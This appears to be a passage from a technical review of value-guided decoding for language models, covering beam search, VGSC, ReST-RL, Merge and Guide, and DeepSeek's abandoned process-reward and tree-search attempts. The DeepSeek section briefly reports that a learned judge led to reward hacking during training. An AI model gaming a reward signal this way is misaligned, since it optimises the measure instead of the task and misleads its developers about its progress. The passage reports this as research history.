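The oldest form of beam search uses no separate critic. It keeps the token sequences to which the language model gives the highest probability. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, treat this as maximising a learned value too, because a model's logits can be read as Q-values. With $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, no rewards before the end and values that satisfy the Bellman equation, the log probabilities of a sequence add up to

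$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) = Q(s_T, a_T) - V(s_0)$$

All the sequences start from the same prompt, so ranking them by total probability is the same as ranking them by their last Q-value. For text unlike the model's training examples, that value may be far too high.

Beam search made the larger models much less accurate. The untrained Qwen-2.5-7B base model solved 85.3% of GSM8K problems when it took the most probable token each time, but 58.7% with a beam of five. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, its score fell from 54.6% to 8.8%. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained a few points from beam search on every benchmark.

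Zhang and colleagues add a term to the training loss that raises the model's implicit values along the example solutions. Each logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, which tends to make the model more confident on familiar text. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model after training on about 10,000 solutions:

| Benchmark | Most probable token, ordinary training | Beam of five, ordinary training | Most probable token, extra term | Beam of five, extra term |
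|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.3 | 54.7 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | 56.0 | 41.4 | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| GaoKao | 51.9 | 28.6 | 49.1 | 51.4 |

The extra term fixed beam search, raising its scores by 19 to 33 points. But taking the most probable token at each step after ordinary training already worked nearly as well as the improved beam search on MATH-500, and about equally well on the other two benchmarks.

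The Q-value explanation is less well supported than the results. Its derivation requires the logits to satisfy the Bellman equation, but ordinary training on example solutions doesn't ensure that they do. A sum of log probabilities also tends to favour short sequences, because each extra token lowers the sum, and the experiments don't separate this effect from that of overestimated values.

### Sampling in place of maximising

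Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, keep the learned scores but give up on keeping only the top-rated candidates. Their method, VGSC, uses two scores between 0 and 1. $V$ estimates whether the latest step is correct, and $\hat Q$ estimates whether the solution so far will lead to the right answer. The base model proposes a step, and the program accepts it with probability

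$$w = \left(V\hat Q\right)^{\alpha}$$

The program is less likely to accept a step when $\alpha$ is larger. If $V\hat Q$ is 0.9, the program accepts the step 90% of the time when $\alpha$ is 1 and 35% of the time when $\alpha$ is 10. After five rejections, it picks one of the five rejected steps at random, with probability proportional to $w/(1-w)$. It writes five solutions independently in this way and returns the most common answer.

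The two scores measure different things. For example, restating the problem gets a high $V$ because it is a correct step, but it brings the solution no closer. The exact formula for stepwise guidance justifies combining the scores, because the probability that a solution is correct is the product of the probabilities for its past and future steps. If both scores were exact, every accepted step would follow the target distribution, and only the fallback after five rejections would introduce bias. The program used this fallback in about 46% of steps with $\alpha = 1$, and in up to 71% with $\alpha = 20$.

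Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks in maths, science, common sense and logic, with a generator of 1.5 billion parameters and verifiers of 7 billion. The step verifier had been trained on solutions to problems from MATH, one of the five. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks | Tokens written per problem |
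|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unguided answer | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 587 |
| Majority vote over 25 unguided answers | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 | 14,778 |
| Vote over 25, weighted by the verifier | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 | 14,791 |
| Beam search on step correctness | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 | 19,837 |
| Beam search on future success | 80.1 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 12,337 |
| Beam search on future success, with a vote | 79.0 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 12,639 |
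| VGSC with α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 | 15,179 |

Maximising a learned score clearly made the returned answers worse on ScienceQA, unlike in the perplexity experiments. Compared with a single unguided answer, beam search on step correctness gained almost 7 points on MATH but lost 11 on ScienceQA, a loss far larger than the standard errors. This search also produced about 60% more text than the one using $\hat Q$, which is consistent with it favouring steps that were correct but made no progress.

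VGSC differs from beam search in several ways at once, so the headline comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from sampling. A further experiment gave the methods the same scores:

| Score used | Beam search | Beam search with a vote | VGSC, α = 5 | VGSC, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step correctness | 46.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 61.8 |
| Future success | 58.7 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| Both | 53.6 | 60.8 | 61.9 | 63.1 |

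When step correctness is the score, voting accounts for most of the improvement over plain beam search, and sampling adds another 4 to 5 points. With future success alone as the score, sampling was worse than beam search with a vote at one setting of $\alpha$ and better at the other. The best setting, $\alpha = 10$, strongly favours the higher scores, so it is also rather close to maximisation within each set of five proposals. The more important difference may be that VGSC's five solutions never compete. In beam search, one overrated solution can push out all the others, and a vote among its descendants then corrects very little.

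When Fadeeva and colleagues increased the search budget, beam search stayed competitive on MATH but began to do worse on the less familiar benchmarks. On ScienceQA, the decline for step correctness started at a beam width of about three. The researchers also added random noise to the verifiers' scores on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks. Accuracy generally fell, but VGSC was comparatively stable, most clearly on ScienceQA. Random noise is a fairly mild test because it doesn't consistently favour any type of bad step. The decline on the less familiar benchmarks is stronger evidence that beam search exploits a verifier's systematic mistakes.

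VGSC used around 140 times as much computation per problem as generating a single answer, much of it to run the verifiers. It also needs a second verifier trained on the outcomes of sampled continuations. Its advantage depends on verifiers that suit the task. Guidance was less useful on the common-sense questions when the verifier was much smaller.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards and tree search

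DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process rewards and tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned both early on. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes these failures in an appendix. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, lists the reasons for dropping the process reward model. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge also leads to reward hacking during training, and retraining the judge to keep up complicates the process.

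DeepSeek based its tree search on AlphaZero's. A trained value model guided the search to answers, and DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on those answers. This loop steadily improved the value estimates in AlphaZero but not at DeepSeek, partly because a value model that can judge small steps in a text is difficult to train, and a poor one leads the search to poor training data.

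This account is often useful as a warning, but it concerns training more than inference. *DeepSeek-R1* accepts that tree search with a trained value model can improve a language model's answers. The attempt to keep improving the model through its own searches failed. The appendix describes the failures only in words, so readers can't tell how close the attempts came to working. DeepSeek instead trained its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, using GRPO with rule-based rewards for the final answer and its format.

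### Where learned values guide text now

Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, had more success with tree search for programming. They first trained a language model with a variant of GRPO. They then froze it, collected partial programs by tree search and trained a value model to predict the share of tests that the finished program would pass. Each step in the search was one line of code. They used the value model's predictions to choose which partial programs to extend and to select the final answer.

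On 500 programming problems, the trained Qwen3-8B model scored 0.565 without search and 0.642 with it. Most of that gain didn't require stepwise guidance. When the same model wrote 260 complete programs and the same value model picked the best, the score was 0.619 in about the same time, 41.5 seconds per problem. The remaining difference of 0.023 could be due to chance.

The value model also worked reasonably well beyond its training data. One trained on the original Qwen3-8B still raised the later version's score to 0.630. Without any training on maths, it raised the original model's score on MATH from 0.780 to 0.828. It probably helped that Zhoubian and colleagues trained the value model on partial programs collected by the same kind of search that later used it. Unlike beam search, their tree search can also return to a branch it has neglected.

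Other researchers use learned values to control style and content. In Xie, Zhang and colleagues' *Merge and Guide* (2025), a user sets the relative importance of qualities such as factual accuracy and completeness. The system blends the value models for these qualities into one, which adjusts the probabilities of the next token, so it doesn't have to run each value model separately. Earlier methods that ran a reward model on each of the top $k$ tokens multiplied the computation needed to generate text by nearly $k$. Xie and colleagues also found that some base models are easier to steer than others, so their system also adapts the base model to the user's preferences.

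VGSC, from 2026, is a more recent example. All three are research systems, so they aren't evidence of how often companies use learned values in their products.

Reasoning models can also explore alternatives by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again within one long text. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) argue that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 have learned to search in this way. They cite o1's larger advantage on harder maths problems and its much longer answers. Neither observation shows that the model compares estimated values as it writes, and a model can backtrack without doing so. If these models do search, the search is part of the learned policy, so no separate critic has to score their partial answers.
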